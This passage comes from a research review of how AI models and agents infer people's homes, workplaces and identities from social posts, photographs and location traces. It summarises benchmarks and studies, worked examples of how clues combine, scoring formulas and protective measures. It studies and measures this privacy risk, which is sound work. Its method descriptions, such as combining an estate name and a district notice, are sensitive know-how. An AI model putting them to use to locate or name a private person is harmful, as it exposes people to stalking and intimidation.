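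An agent might locate someone's flat from a photograph and find their workplace on an employer's staff page. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* adds that a model may extract a more exact location from a casual photograph than the person who shared it meant to disclose. For example, Ines might tag only her city in a picture that shows the corner of her street.

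Two studies from June 2026 tested agents that combine evidence in this way. Both teams withheld their prompts and code from the public on ethical grounds, so outsiders can't simply rerun the agents to check the results.

### Fifty invented people

Peng and colleagues examined the public accounts of 318 real people on Instagram and Rednote, a Chinese platform for sharing everyday life, and recorded general patterns in how posts reveal personal information. They then had a language model invent 50 people with 28 personal facts each. The model chose which facts each person would expose, spread the clues across ten posts per person and wrote the posts. An image model illustrated them, and seven people corrected the images. The final set has 500 posts and 1,569 images. Some of the clues point to real public places, so an agent can look them up.

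The posts expose 781 facts, about 16 per person. Only 8.0% are explicit, 28.6% require some interpretation of a single post, and the remaining 63.4% require combining posts.

The table shows how well four systems recovered the exposed facts. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for exact answers and for sensitive facts. The last three columns show where the clues were.

| System | All exposed facts | Text of one post | Images of one post | Several posts |
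|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Text and images, one post at a time | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| One agent with tools | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Argus, the researchers' own agent | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

(The last column covers 50.7% of the facts, not 63.4%, because the benchmark's labels for difficulty and for type of leakage don't match exactly.)

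These results broadly support the third view. Adding images raised the overall score by half, from 0.22 to 0.33, and more than doubled it for facts whose clues were in a picture. The agent with tools scored another 0.11 higher. Some of that gain may not come from the tools, because this agent also considered a person's posts together, while the system it was compared with analysed each post separately and merged the results.

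The study provides less evidence about metadata. The text-only system already received posting times and the IP region, so the 0.22 includes whatever they contributed, and none of the published comparisons removes them. When a platform displays a user's region, that label may provide much of the information needed to identify the country or province, but it can't distinguish one street from another.

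Argus scored 0.11 higher than the single agent, though both had the same tools. The gain was 0.05 when the clue was in the text of one post and 0.17 when the clues were spread across several posts. Argus differs mainly in keeping a record of guesses it can't yet confirm, linked to the evidence for each, and returning to them when a later post is relevant.

Peng and colleagues describe how this worked for one invented person's home. A picture in one post showed the name of a housing estate, but estates in several cities had that name. A later post contained small print with the name of a district and a notice about a property management fee. The district showed which city the estate was in, and the fee notice suggested that the person lived there rather than visiting. In the terms used for Piet, the district helped with locating and the fee notice with labelling. The single agent could see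 both posts but did not connect them, and its answer remained vague.

The researchers also removed parts of Argus one at a time. Without the linked record of evidence, its score on facts spread over several posts fell from 0.56 to 0.38, about the same as the single agent's. Without the component that chooses what to look up or re-examine, the overall score fell to 0.42. Without the step that checks evidence, Argus got more facts right at some level of detail (74% instead of 71%). But its score fell from 0.55 to 0.50, apparently because it made more broad guesses, which are little help in finding a home even when they are correct.

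It's unclear how much of this applies to homes and workplaces. The 28 kinds of fact include pets, hobbies, religious belief, occupation and home address, but not the location of a person's workplace. Peng and colleagues don't report a separate score for home addresses. The closest figure is for a group of six facts: home address, occupation, education, income, spending and property. On this group, text alone scored 0.20, the single agent 0.43 and Argus 0.56. Argus could have reached that score whether it inferred home addresses very well or rather poorly.

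The researchers also dropped or rewrote any exposed fact that the posts didn't support well enough, so in principle an agent could always find the clues it needed. Piet's real posts might not contain such clues. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how much images and tools help when the clues exist than of how often the clues exist.

Argus averaged 8.9 minutes per person, compared with half a minute for the text-only system. Someone using Argus could still investigate hundreds of people in a few days.

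### Agents that received the coordinates

In the second study, *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) considered someone who has bought a phone's location history from a data broker and wants to know whose phone it is. They removed the main difficulty at the start by giving their agents coordinates and times, then tested whether the agents could find the owner's name.

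Forty-three people in Switzerland consented to the experiment and supplied their real home and work addresses. For ethical reasons, the researchers simulated three weeks of phone positions around each person's two addresses, with realistic errors and gaps, instead of using real movements.

The system, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, first identified the home and the workplace. It then converted both to addresses and searched public sources for a person who matched them. It stopped whenever the evidence at one step was too weak to justify the next. Thees and colleagues had developed the system on six other traces and did not change it during the final test.

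The system gave a name in 19 cases, and 18 of the names were correct. The researchers had also searched for the participants themselves and judged that public sources were sufficient to identify 25 of them. The same 18 successes therefore give three different percentages:

$$\frac{18}{43} \approx 42\% \qquad \frac{18}{25} = 72\% \qquad \frac{18}{19} \approx 95\%$$

The first figure is the system's coverage and the last is its precision. The 72% measures how well it did on people who could be identified at all. With only 43 participants, the 42% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

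Precision was high partly because the system withheld names when the evidence was weak. Of the seven identifiable people it failed to name, it placed two in the right household but couldn't tell which member owned the phone. For two others, it found the right name but rejected the evidence as insufficient. A less scrupulous operator could presumably lower the threshold and get more names, along with more mistakes.

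Each attempt cost an average of $2.24 and took 17 minutes without human involvement. The system finished all 43 within a day because it worked on four people at a time. Thees and colleagues didn't time a human investigator on the same cases.

### Why simulated traces made labelling easy

In the simulation, people were at home in the morning, in the evening and at night, and at work during the day. The program also added short leisure stops, but hardly any at night. The system labelled the places using the usual rule that people spend nights and weekends at home and weekdays at work. The simulated data and the labelling rule relied on the same assumption about people's daily routines.

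De Sojo and colleagues found that workplaces are harder to identify in real phone data. The Swiss simulation would have had Piet spend his nights at home and his days at the hospital, and the system would have identified both places easily. In fact, he spends his nights at the hospital and his days at home.

Locating people mostly meant converting coordinates to addresses. Even this step could fail, and in one case the system inferred the wrong house number and so identified the wrong household. But it never had to work out which city, district or street a person lived in, which a model must do when posts carry no coordinates.

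The study is therefore mainly a test of naming. The agents seem to do much better than Krumm's method, which named about 5% of drivers. Their 42% is a fairer comparison with that figure than the 72% Thees and colleagues use, because Krumm's percentage covers all the drivers, including those missing from the directory. Krumm also used real car journeys and one American directory, while the agents had tidier data and could search the whole web as well as Swiss public registers. Nobody ran a simpler method on the Swiss data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the agents.

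Public sources may reveal workplaces more easily than homes. Of the 43 participants, 33 appeared by name on a company's website, but only 19 were in a public residential register, and 17 had their name and home address on some other site. However, this was a convenience sample, and a company's website doesn't always show which office someone works in.

For someone who posts without coordinates, these results matter only after a model has found the right building some other way. Photographs are the most obvious way it might do that.

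### How closely models can locate a photograph

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took 500 photographs in six parts of California, from Sacramento to San Diego. They posed for many of them to imitate the selfies and casual pictures that people post. They tested 13 models or model settings on the photographs without their location metadata, and compared the results with those of 268 people who had little or no experience of locating photographs.

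The table shows some of the results when each model or person gave one answer per photograph. The median error covers only photographs that received a usable answer. The last column gives the share of all photographs placed within 564 metres (1,850 feet), the distance within which California's privacy law treats a location as "precise".

| | Gave a usable answer | Median error | Within 564 m |
|---|---|---|---|
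| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 30.9 km | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |

GPT-4o gave a usable answer for only 13% of the photographs, probably the easiest ones, so its median error, by far the lowest, makes it look more accurate than it was. Across all the photographs, it did no better than the human volunteers. The best models placed about three times as many photographs within 564 metres of the correct location as the volunteers did, and this comparison supports the third view.

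A median error of between four and six kilometres is still too large to identify a home. All the pictures came from California, and although the models were not given this information, the errors might be larger for pictures from around the world.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Not Where You Think*, using 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, 97 of them from the Californian set. They excluded famous landmarks and pictures that directly revealed their location. Using the researchers' own procedure, Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 9.2 kilometres and placed 25.7% of the photographs within one kilometre. GPT-5-mini had a median error of 28.9 kilometres and placed 17.0% within one kilometre. Both are smaller, cheaper models, and locating a picture cost 12 to 18 cents.

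The errors were very uneven. Gemini's average error was 521 kilometres, more than fifty times its median, because a few guesses were on the wrong continent or nearly that far off. The easiest quarter of photographs expose a person's location to within a short walk, while the failures hardly expose it at all, so the average is a poor measure of any one person's risk.

Shi and colleagues also examined which details Gemini relied on. Vegetation, climate and terrain were usually enough to identify the right region. Small local details mattered more when the model got within one kilometre, and a sign of some kind played a part in 69% of these cases. Finding the city and finding the street differ in much the same way when the evidence is text.

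### Photographs of homes

Luo and colleagues distinguished pictures of an identifiable person in a public place from pictures that showed a home or its immediate surroundings. The share that models placed within 564 metres was about 11 percentage points lower for the homes than for the public places, and almost three points lower still when the picture showed both a home and a person. The researchers regard the pictures of homes as more sensitive, so the models were least accurate on the pictures where a correct answer would do the most harm.

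One plausible reason is that homes look alike. A restaurant has its name over the door, while a house has at most a number. People also take many pictures indoors, and neither study provides much evidence about those. Shi and colleagues collected only photographs of outdoor scenes, and Luo and colleagues took theirs in public or semi-public settings. A model may be able to infer little more than the style of the kitchen from Ines's picture of a loaf on a worktop, unless something recognisable is visible through the window.

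Correctly locating a photograph shows where the camera was, as a coordinate would, but not whether the photographer lives there. Luo and colleagues knew which pictures showed homes because they had staged them, and they measured only whether the models could find the place. With real posts, a model would first have to determine whether a doorway belongs to the author, a friend or a holiday let. A caption such as "home at last" may settle this easily, which gives an agent that uses both the text and the picture a real advantage over one that uses only one of them.

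### When models can look around

A person who posts a photograph chooses what is in the frame. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models without that restriction, using stored street-level panoramas in which they could turn, zoom in and move along the road to look for clues.

In one task, the models had to name the country, state, city or street they were in. The five best models on this task named the right country in 82% to 89% of cases but the right street in only 27% to 46%. There were just 11 questions about streets, so each of these models got three to five right. That sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but the drop from country to street is so large that chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

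In another task the models had to give coordinates, as in the online game GeoGuessr. On locations from the game's world championship finals, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had an average score equivalent to an error of 207 kilometres. For the better of the two finalists in each round, the equivalent error was 70 kilometres. These distances are converted from points, and a few bad guesses can raise them a lot, so they aren't comparable with the medians for photographs. Some models also lost many points by running out of steps or declining to answer.

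Claude Opus 4.8 and most of the other models that Mao and colleagues tested this way scored higher when they had to stay in one place than when they could move around. A single spot often contained enough for a good estimate of the region, and exploring used up steps that the models needed to reach an answer. This suggests that a model can often work out roughly where a posted photograph was taken, even though it can't move around in the scene. Identifying the street is presumably harder from a still picture, because the model would have to go and find a sign.

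### Whether looking things up helps

Tools are important to the third view, but the evidence on web search for photographs is mixed. Mao and colleagues gave 13 models the option to search. Seven did better on the championship locations, but only four did better on a second set of places. Search most helped models that would otherwise have declined to answer. Others used up their steps searching, and one scored zero on every championship location.

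Shi and colleagues found a smaller effect in both directions with GPT-5-mini. When they simply asked the model where each photograph was taken, it placed 7.6% of them within one kilometre of the true location. Web search raised this to 11.1% but lowered the share within 25 kilometres from 39.2% to 37.5%. Their procedure, which also used web search but organised the reasoning into stages, placed 17.0% within one kilometre and 48.4% within 25.

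Argus outscored an agent with identical tools in a similar way. In both studies, web access helped less than one would expect until the researchers also gave the model a disciplined way to use it. This qualifies the third view without refuting it. An ordinary user who asks a chatbot about a photograph will probably do worse than these systems did, but someone willing to build such a system could do better than the simple tests suggest.

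### Whether pictures and words combine

Suppose Ines mentions that she lives "near the botanical garden" and posts a picture of her street. An agent ought to start from the garden and use the picture to find the right street nearby. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested a similar task with street-level pictures from 109 places in 30 cities. Five models were told that the user had taken the picture near a named place. This was true but imprecise, since the place was 0.5 to 6 kilometres away.

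When the models saw only the picture, their accuracy varied widely from place to place. At 44 of the sites, the answers were usually within one kilometre, with Claude Opus 5 coming that close 85% of the time and Gemini 3.6 Flash 92%. At the other 65 sites, they did so only 34% and 47% of the time. Some difference is expected because Zhang and Wang sorted the sites by how well the five models did on them. The sites are dense, walkable districts popular with tourists, which models probably know better than an average suburb.

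The hint had the most influence at the 65 difficult sites, where the typical error was as large as the distance from the site to the place in the hint. The models had in effect repeated the hint. If the picture shows a wall with no identifying features, a model given the botanical garden as a hint will tend to answer with the botanical garden. Where the picture was informative, the typical error was between a quarter and two thirds of the distance to the hinted place, so the models got closer than they could have with the hint alone.

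This result complicates the idea that several weak clues add up to a precise location. Combining a vague remark with an uninformative picture gave a location no more precise than the remark alone, though the picture may have appeared to confirm it. The test somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the models had to name a place and could not abstain.

In a second experiment, Zhang and Wang found that checking a guess was no easier for the five models than making one. They showed the models a picture with the name of a place and asked whether the picture was taken within 150 metres of it. None of the models could reliably distinguish the right place from one just outside that limit. When they wrongly accepted a place, they reported at least 80% confidence in 83.8% of cases.

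The models in this experiment had only a picture and a name, so their results are weaker evidence against Argus, which depends on checking its guesses. An agent can compare the picture with published photographs of the place or look for a second clue in another post, as Argus did with the housing estate. The experiment does show that a model's own judgment that a picture looks like the right street should not be trusted.

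### Replaced, supplied or still missing

Peng and colleagues come closest to replacing the coordinates. In their housing estate example, pictures and public sources supplied both the place and the evidence that the person lived there. But there is no score for home addresses, and one example can't show whether Argus does this regularly. The test doesn't cover workplaces.

Thees and colleagues' results are strong evidence that an agent can use a known home and workplace to find a person's name. They are not evidence that an agent can infer those locations from posts, because the coordinates were supplied.

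Some photographs can substitute for missing coordinates. In tests by Luo, Shi and their respective colleagues, the better systems located about a fifth to a quarter of the pictures to within 564 metres or one kilometre, depending on the test. They could not place the rest that precisely, although they could often name the right city.

People usually post more than one picture, of course. If a model had a one-in-five chance with each photograph of Ines's street and every photograph were an independent attempt, ten of them would give it a good chance of at least one success:

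$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The attempts aren't independent, because a street with no distinctive features in the first picture will probably have none in the tenth. Someone using the model would also have to recognise which of the ten answers was good. Nobody has measured how much a series of photographs from the same home improves on a single one.

Even a success by the 564-metre standard leaves an area of about one square kilometre:

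$$\pi \times 0.564^2 \approx 1.0$$

The Swiss system had the right coordinates but went wrong when it misread a single house number. An agent starting from photographs would have to use whatever else the person has posted to get from a square kilometre to one address. At the density of an average Los Angeles postcode area, about 2,500 people live in a square kilometre.

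## How exact the answers are and whose posts were tested

Suppose a model reads Ines's posts and correctly names the district where she lives, but not the street. Staab and colleagues would have counted this as correct if their label for her was the city. Peng and colleagues would have given it most of the credit. Drakonakis and colleagues would have counted it as wrong, because LPAuditor had to find the building. People could therefore cite the same answer as evidence that text is enough or that it can't replace coordinates.

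Much of the disagreement between the three views comes from differences like this. The studies also differ in whose posts they used and whether a system could decline to answer.

### What each study scored

| Study | Input | People sampled | Finest location scored | Abstention allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krumm | Positions and times of car journeys | 172 of Krumm's colleagues and their relatives | House number | No |
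| Drakonakis and colleagues | Coordinates and times of tweets | 2,047 Twitter users whose tweets gave away their homes | Building | Not counted separately |
| Staab and colleagues | Text of comments | 520 Reddit users from selected forums | Usually a city | No, models had to guess |
| Lermen and colleagues | Mostly text of forum posts | Hacker News and Reddit users | None (they scored identity) | Yes |
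| Luo and colleagues | Photographs | No users, 500 pictures taken for the study | Distance from the camera | Yes |
| Peng and colleagues | Text, images, posting times and IP region | 50 invented people | Address or housing estate | Yes, but it scored the same as an error |
| Thees and colleagues | Simulated coordinates and times | 43 Swiss volunteers | Household | Yes |

None of these studies tested whether a model could find the right building from real people's posts without coordinates. Those that required a building or household for real people supplied coordinates. Staab and colleagues withheld coordinates but usually accepted a city as the answer. Peng and colleagues also withheld coordinates and scored addresses, but the people were invented. Text is therefore quite possibly enough to find a city but not a building, in which case the first two views hardly conflict.

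LPAuditor's results are also slightly less exact than "building" suggests. After merging, the home clusters had an average maximum radius of about 60 metres, which can include several buildings on a dense street. Drakonakis and colleagues scored each answer as right or wrong and did not measure distances, because they considered that more suitable for coarser methods. A wrong workplace across the road from the right one therefore counts the same as one in another city.

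Even people who read the same posts disagree about how specific an answer should be. Of the 24 disagreements between the two readers in the study by Staab and colleagues, only seven were serious. In the rest, one label was less precise than the other (Massachusetts instead of Boston, for example) or the two fell into neighbouring categories. The annotators for *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a study of agents that build profiles of people, agreed more than 95% of the time. Most of their disagreements were also about detail, such as whether someone taught in a computer science department or just worked in computer science. That difference matters a great deal when inferring a workplace, because only the more specific answer points towards a building.

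### Scoring how much an answer exposes

Peng and colleagues designed their exposure score to deal with this problem. For each fact $j$ that a person's posts expose, $g_j$ is the granularity of the system's answer, from 0 for a wrong or missing answer to 1 for a fully specific one. The other quantity, $s_j$, is the fact's sensitivity, from 1 to 5. The score is the average granularity, weighted by sensitivity:

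$$\text{exposure score} = \frac{\sum_j g_j s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Sensitivity depends on the person as well as the kind of fact. Being a teacher rates low, while being an undercover police officer rates 5. The rating guidelines give a home address as an example of level 4.

Suppose that Noor, an invented user, has moved to get away from a former partner, so her address rates 5. Her employer rates 3 and her hobby 1. Assume also that each step from country through province, city and district to address adds 0.2 to the granularity. A system names her employer and hobby exactly but finds her home only to the city:

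| Fact | Granularity | Sensitivity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.6 | 5 | 3 |
| Employer | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Hobby | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 9 | 7 |

Under yes-or-no scoring, all three answers are correct and the system gets 100%. Its exposure score is 7/9, or 0.78. It loses the other 0.22 on Noor's home, because her former partner still wouldn't know where in the city to look.

The score improves on yes-or-no accuracy, but the score alone can't show how well a system finds homes. A system that found only Noor's exact address would score 5/9, or 0.56. That is lower than 0.78, even though the system would be far more dangerous to Noor. To compare systems on homes, we would need to see the granularity of their home answers separately.

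The choice of measure can even change which system looks better. Without its checking step, Peng and colleagues' agent Argus did better on yes-or-no accuracy (0.74 instead of 0.71) but worse on the exposure score (0.50 instead of 0.55). Average granularity, without the weighting for sensitivity, also fell, from 0.60 to 0.57. Since wrong answers count as zero in both accuracy and granularity, dividing one by the other gives the average granularity of the correct answers alone:

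$$\text{with checking: } \frac{0.60}{0.71} \approx 0.85 \qquad \text{without: } \frac{0.57}{0.74} \approx 0.77$$

The correct answers were therefore vaguer in the version without checking. Someone who wanted to know how often a model can infer anything at all about a person would prefer that version, but the full version would probably be more worrying to anyone concerned about addresses.

GPT-5.5, the main language model inside Argus, also graded all these answers. This could have favoured Argus, but it probably made little difference. Two people checked a sample of the grades, and their final judgments of how specific the answers were matched the model's in 91.2% of cases. Agreement was higher for exact facts such as home addresses, and the main systems ranked in the same order under the human grades.

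### Twitter users who wrote that they were at home

Drakonakis and colleagues built LPAuditor's test groups from people who had tweeted phrases such as "I'm home", which could have made the test too easy. People who announce that they are at home may also post from home more than others do, which would make their home clusters larger and easier to find.

To see whether their choice of test users had inflated the results, the researchers also checked LPAuditor's answers for 100 users from outside the test groups. They confirmed 89 of the homes and couldn't decide the other 11. Of the workplaces, 45 were right, 30 were wrong and 25 couldn't be decided. Depending on the undecidable cases, LPAuditor was right about 89% to 100% of these homes and 45% to 70% of the workplaces. Both ranges include the results of the main test, so the choice of users doesn't seem to have inflated those results much.

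It is a little suspicious, though, that the researchers found no wrong homes. LPAuditor chose the wrong home for about 7% of the people in the main test, which would mean about seven errors among 100 users. The most likely explanation is that most of the errors are among the 11 undecidable cases. If LPAuditor picks a friend's flat, the tweets from that flat may contain nothing about being at home, and a reader can't tell whether the answer is wrong or the user just never mentioned it. The researchers were also checking answers the program had already given, which may have made them more willing to agree than if they had looked for each home themselves.

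The check also can't show how well LPAuditor would work on people with fewer than ten geotagged tweets, because the check and the main test drew on the same two pools of users. Those pools excluded most Twitter users.

### Comments from revealing forums

The 381 revealing forums that Staab and colleagues chose include ones for most US states and for dozens of cities around the world. Posts from these forums make it easier for the models to infer a writer's location even when the forums' names are hidden, because people in a forum about Houston write about Houston.

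The restriction applied to the comments as well as to the people. If someone had written 20 comments about Houston's traffic and 500 about a video game, the models would have seen only the comments about traffic, unless the game's forum was also on the list. The selected comments are therefore much richer in local clues than a person's full history. But a full history would contain some clues from outside these forums, and the profiles in the study averaged only 11 comments. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but a model given a random handful of someone's comments would surely do worse.

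Even with these forums and a search engine, the readers couldn't work out where 269 of the 520 people lived. This is probably the best evidence in the study that many people's posts don't contain the answer, although a better model might find clues that the readers missed.

Dropping the labels that the readers were less than "quite certain" about removed about a tenth of the total. This was sensible, since answers can't be reliably scored against labels that may be wrong. But a model would likely also struggle with the cases that left a careful reader unsure, so removing them raises its measured accuracy.

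The makeup of Reddit's users may also make a model's guesses more accurate. Users come disproportionately from a few large US states and from English-speaking countries, according to *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*. A model with few clues can therefore do fairly well by guessing a populous part of the United States.

### Invented people whose posts contain the clues

Using invented people avoids exposing anyone and guarantees that the right answers are known. It also means the researchers decide how much the posts give away. In Peng and colleagues' benchmark, each person was cautious, balanced or careless about privacy, so some gave away more than others. Peng and colleagues state that they did not design the benchmark to estimate how common such exposure is.

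They based the patterns on 318 real accounts, but those weren't typical either. Annotators looked for accounts that posted about subjects such as health, money and daily routines. They kept only those with at least 20 public posts in six months and plenty of visible context, and rejected any made up mainly of close-ups or minimalist pictures. An account like Ines's might not have qualified if it consisted mostly of loaves on a worktop.

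The invented posts look realistic. In a survey of 104 people, average ratings of the profiles' authenticity ranged from 3.5 to 3.9 out of 5, and participants were poor at telling the generated images from real photographs. But a post that looks ordinary can still contain more clues than most real posts.

Synthetic pictures may also be easier for software to read. *PAL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of invented photo albums, compared its data with real albums, which had shorter captions, more missing geotags and less legible text. On its measure of text recognition, the median was 17% for the real albums and 82.4% for the synthetic ones. Image models often garble small lettering, so Peng and colleagues had annotators correct the text on signs, tickets and screenshots so that software could read it. The decisive clue in their housing estate example was the small print on a notice, which in a real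 photograph might be blurred or half out of the frame.

How much images help also depends on where the designers put the clues. For Peng and colleagues, adding images raised the overall score by half. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), which also used synthetic profiles, found that with some models images added little for location, apparently because the text often stated it already. These results don't necessarily conflict, since a photograph of the skyline is redundant if a caption names the person's city but may be the only clue if it doesn't. Finding out which situation is more common would require looking at real accounts.

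### Volunteers

Volunteers can confirm their own addresses, so researchers don't have to infer the correct answers from their posts. But people who agree to be investigated may differ from those who refuse.

Thees and colleagues didn't screen their 43 Swiss volunteers for how visible they were online, but 32 of them had LinkedIn profiles. A group with fewer office workers would probably have been harder to identify.

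*Raising Awareness of Location Information Vulnerabilities in Social Media Photos using LLMs* (2025) shows how recruitment can bias a sample in opposite directions. Its 19 participants had to post photographs at least once a week and have at least 100 followers, so they presumably exposed more than the average person. But fifteen were women, which the researchers think reflects women's greater concern about sharing personal information, and people who worry about privacy may well leave more out of their posts. With samples this small and unrepresentative, one can't simply correct the results in one direction.

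### Wrong answers

A wrong location can harm someone who has nothing to do with the posts. If an angry reader asks a model where Piet lives and gets the address of the flat next door, the neighbour receives the threats. Accuracy matters more the closer an answer comes to a single address, because naming the wrong city usually harms nobody in particular.

Wrong answers also tend to be plausible. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models locate pictures well when there is a strong clue they can identify, and otherwise give a best guess that can be far off. Given a picture of Spanish colonial architecture, a model may guess Mexico City, Lima or Madrid, but it is unlikely to choose an arbitrary spot 200 kilometres from any of them, so its errors tend to fall where people live. LPAuditor, by contrast, chooses only among places the user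 has posted from, so if it gets the home wrong, it may well have picked the home of a friend or relative.

The Swiss study gives some idea of how often a cautious system points to the wrong people. There were 16 participants whom public sources couldn't identify even to the household. For 14 of them, the system correctly stopped without naming anyone. It named the wrong person for one and picked the wrong household for the other. Across all 43 cases, it pointed to a person or household 24 times and was right 22 times. At the same rate, a run on 10,000 phones would point to about 465 wrong people or households:

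$$\frac{2}{43} \times 10{,}000 \approx 465$$

Two errors are too few to estimate the error rate reliably, and the true rate could easily be several times lower or higher. The system had coordinates and several checks designed to stop it when the evidence was weak. For example, it could stop before looking for a name if the home was in a large block of flats. A system working from text would usually have less evidence.

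### Why abstention matters

Most of the measures described so far don't reward a system for declining to answer. Staab and colleagues asked the models for three guesses about every attribute, so a model with no evidence still had to name a place. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can infer, but it can't show whether the model can distinguish its guesses from answers supported by evidence.

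Peng and colleagues let Argus leave a question unanswered, but their exposure score gives zero for both a missing answer and a wrong one. The score also covers only the 781 facts that the posts expose, so a system that invented answers for the other 612 facts in the 50 profiles would lose no points. Neither the exposure score nor yes-or-no accuracy counts false claims, so removing Argus's checks may have done more damage than the fall from 0.55 to 0.50 suggests.

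The score can even favour reckless guesses about homes. If a system names the right city but the wrong district, it still gets credit for the city. Suppose that a system is certain of Noor's city and has narrowed her home down to ten housing estates in different districts, all equally likely. If it stops at the city, its granularity is 0.6. If it names one of the estates at random, its expected granularity is higher:

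$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.64$$

The guess improves the score, even though nine times out of ten it sends Noor's former partner to an estate where she doesn't live.

One remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct address earns one point, silence earns none, and a wrong address costs $c$ points. A system that is right with probability $p$ gains from answering only if

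$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If $c$ is 9, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, and if $c$ is 0, it should always guess. The right value depends on who uses the system. A researcher may treat one wrong address as a serious failure, but someone who wants to intimidate a stranger may not care, and would accept much lower confidence than the Swiss system did. So a study should report how many answers a system gives, and how many are wrong, at several confidence levels.

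To benefit from abstaining, a system also needs to judge how likely it is to be right, and the evidence that systems can do this is mixed. The models that Zhang and Wang tested were badly overconfident about whether a picture showed a particular place. The system in *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026), which profiled 14 people from their LinkedIn and Facebook accounts, was underconfident. The participants rated its inferences at 4.73 out of 5 on average, while its own confidence averaged 4.05. However, these inferences were about traits such as interests and tone of writing, and people may agree too readily with a plausible description of themselves, which they would not do with a wrong home address.

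### The comparison that would settle the dispute

The three views lead to different predictions about the same people, so one could test them by trying all the methods on one group. The participants would consent, supply their home and work addresses, and share their public posts. Since few new posts carry coordinates, their phones could privately record where they were each time they posted. A program like LPAuditor would receive those coordinates, while a language model would receive only the posts, first as text, then with images added, and then with tools.

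Hiding the coordinates would require removing any location that an app has automatically written into a post, as in the Foursquare check-ins that Drakonakis and colleagues found among the tweets they studied. Otherwise the model would in effect still have a geotag. An agent with tools might also identify a participant by name and then find their address in a public register. This would endanger the participant, but it would show that the person is identifiable rather than that the posts reveal where they live, so the researchers should count such cases separately.

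They should also score homes and workplaces separately, by the distance between the answer and the true place, and count how often each method gives no answer. The results would be clearest as the share of all participants whom each method placed within 100 metres, one kilometre and so on.

If text alone is enough to locate homes, the model should place many of them within 100 metres without pictures or tools. If text can't replace coordinates, the model should often find the right city but miss the home by kilometres. If images and tools can make up for the missing coordinates, adding them should sharply reduce these errors. The results would also show whether text reveals workplaces more easily than homes, as people's habit of naming their employers suggests.

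The test would need several hundred people. To estimate a share near 50% to within five percentage points, it would take about 385:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{385}} \approx 0.05$$

How the researchers recruited them would also matter. Ideally, the researchers would invite a random sample of a platform's users, including people who rarely mention where they are, and report how many refused.

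No published study appears to have run this comparison. Casoria and Romano came close in one respect, because the participants themselves checked the profiles and marked each extracted item as correct, incorrect or missing. Of the 726 items the system extracted, only 15 were wrong. Four of the errors were among the 48 items in the category that includes place of residence, which had the lowest precision of the seven categories. But the system mostly extracted information stated in the accounts, and the researchers didn't measure distances or test whether it could locate a workplace.

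*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) had a much larger group, with 465 participants. They ran an app that sent data from their phones to language models, and then judged the models' inferences. Depending on what each person allowed, the data could include contacts, calendar entries, up to ten photographs and the phone's current GPS position. This material is private, unlike public posts, and the models could receive the coordinates that the deciding test would have to hide. Still, the study shows that researchers can persuade several hundred people to let a model profile them and to mark its mistakes.

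## Whether removing geotags still protects people

Nobody has run that comparison, but people still have to decide what to leave out of their posts. The three views lead to different advice. If text can't replace coordinates, someone who turns off geotagging and deletes their old tags has removed most of the risk that their home address will be inferred. If text is enough, or if images and tools fill the gap, everything else they publish can still expose it.

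Removing coordinates protects against programs that need them. When LPAuditor had only tweets from after Twitter's 2015 change, it recovered about 7% of the homes it had found before. If Ines deletes the coordinates from her 60 posts, LPAuditor has nothing to cluster. But deleting them doesn't affect what a language model can infer from reading the posts, because it never had the coordinates.

### What each measure blocks

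Labelling and locating can fail separately, so a measure may block one and leave the other intact.

| Measure | Effect on labelling | Effect on locating |
|---|---|---|
| Remove coordinates | Leaves no clusters to label | Blocks it unless the text or pictures reveal the place |
| Round coordinates to 1 km | Little | Stops it at about a square kilometre |
| Round coordinates to 10 km | May block it, if home and work share a square | Stops it at a large part of a city |
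| Remove posting times | Small for homes, larger for workplaces | None |
| Mask place names in text | Little, since "home at last" remains | Removes stated places but not indirect clues |
| Edit clues in photographs | Little | Makes the street and the city much harder to find |

Hiding the times of posts does little to conceal a person's home, because a program can pick the largest cluster of geotags. It does more to conceal a workplace, because the workplace cluster has no predictable rank by size.

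Suppose Ines's app rounds her position to a grid of one-kilometre squares. Her home and office are in different squares, and an analyst can still see which square she posts from at breakfast and around midnight. With ten-kilometre squares, both places might fall into one, and the analyst couldn't tell them apart or find either. Rounding also has an advantage over adding random errors, which tend to average out when someone posts from the same place many times. The rounded position is the same each time, so more posts from that place don't make it more precise.

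Coarse positions can still single people out, though. Thees and colleagues cite earlier work on mobile call records, in which even coarse locations were distinctive enough to identify people. Golle and Partridge's census figures for pairs of home and work areas support the same conclusion.

For this reason, Thees and colleagues want organisations that release location data to use methods with formal privacy guarantees. One such method, geo-indistinguishability, adds controlled random errors to positions, which limits how much a published position reveals about which of several nearby places is the true one. But Shi and colleagues point out that such methods protect only the location data, not what a photograph shows. These methods also leave the text posted with the photograph unprotected.

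### Masking place names

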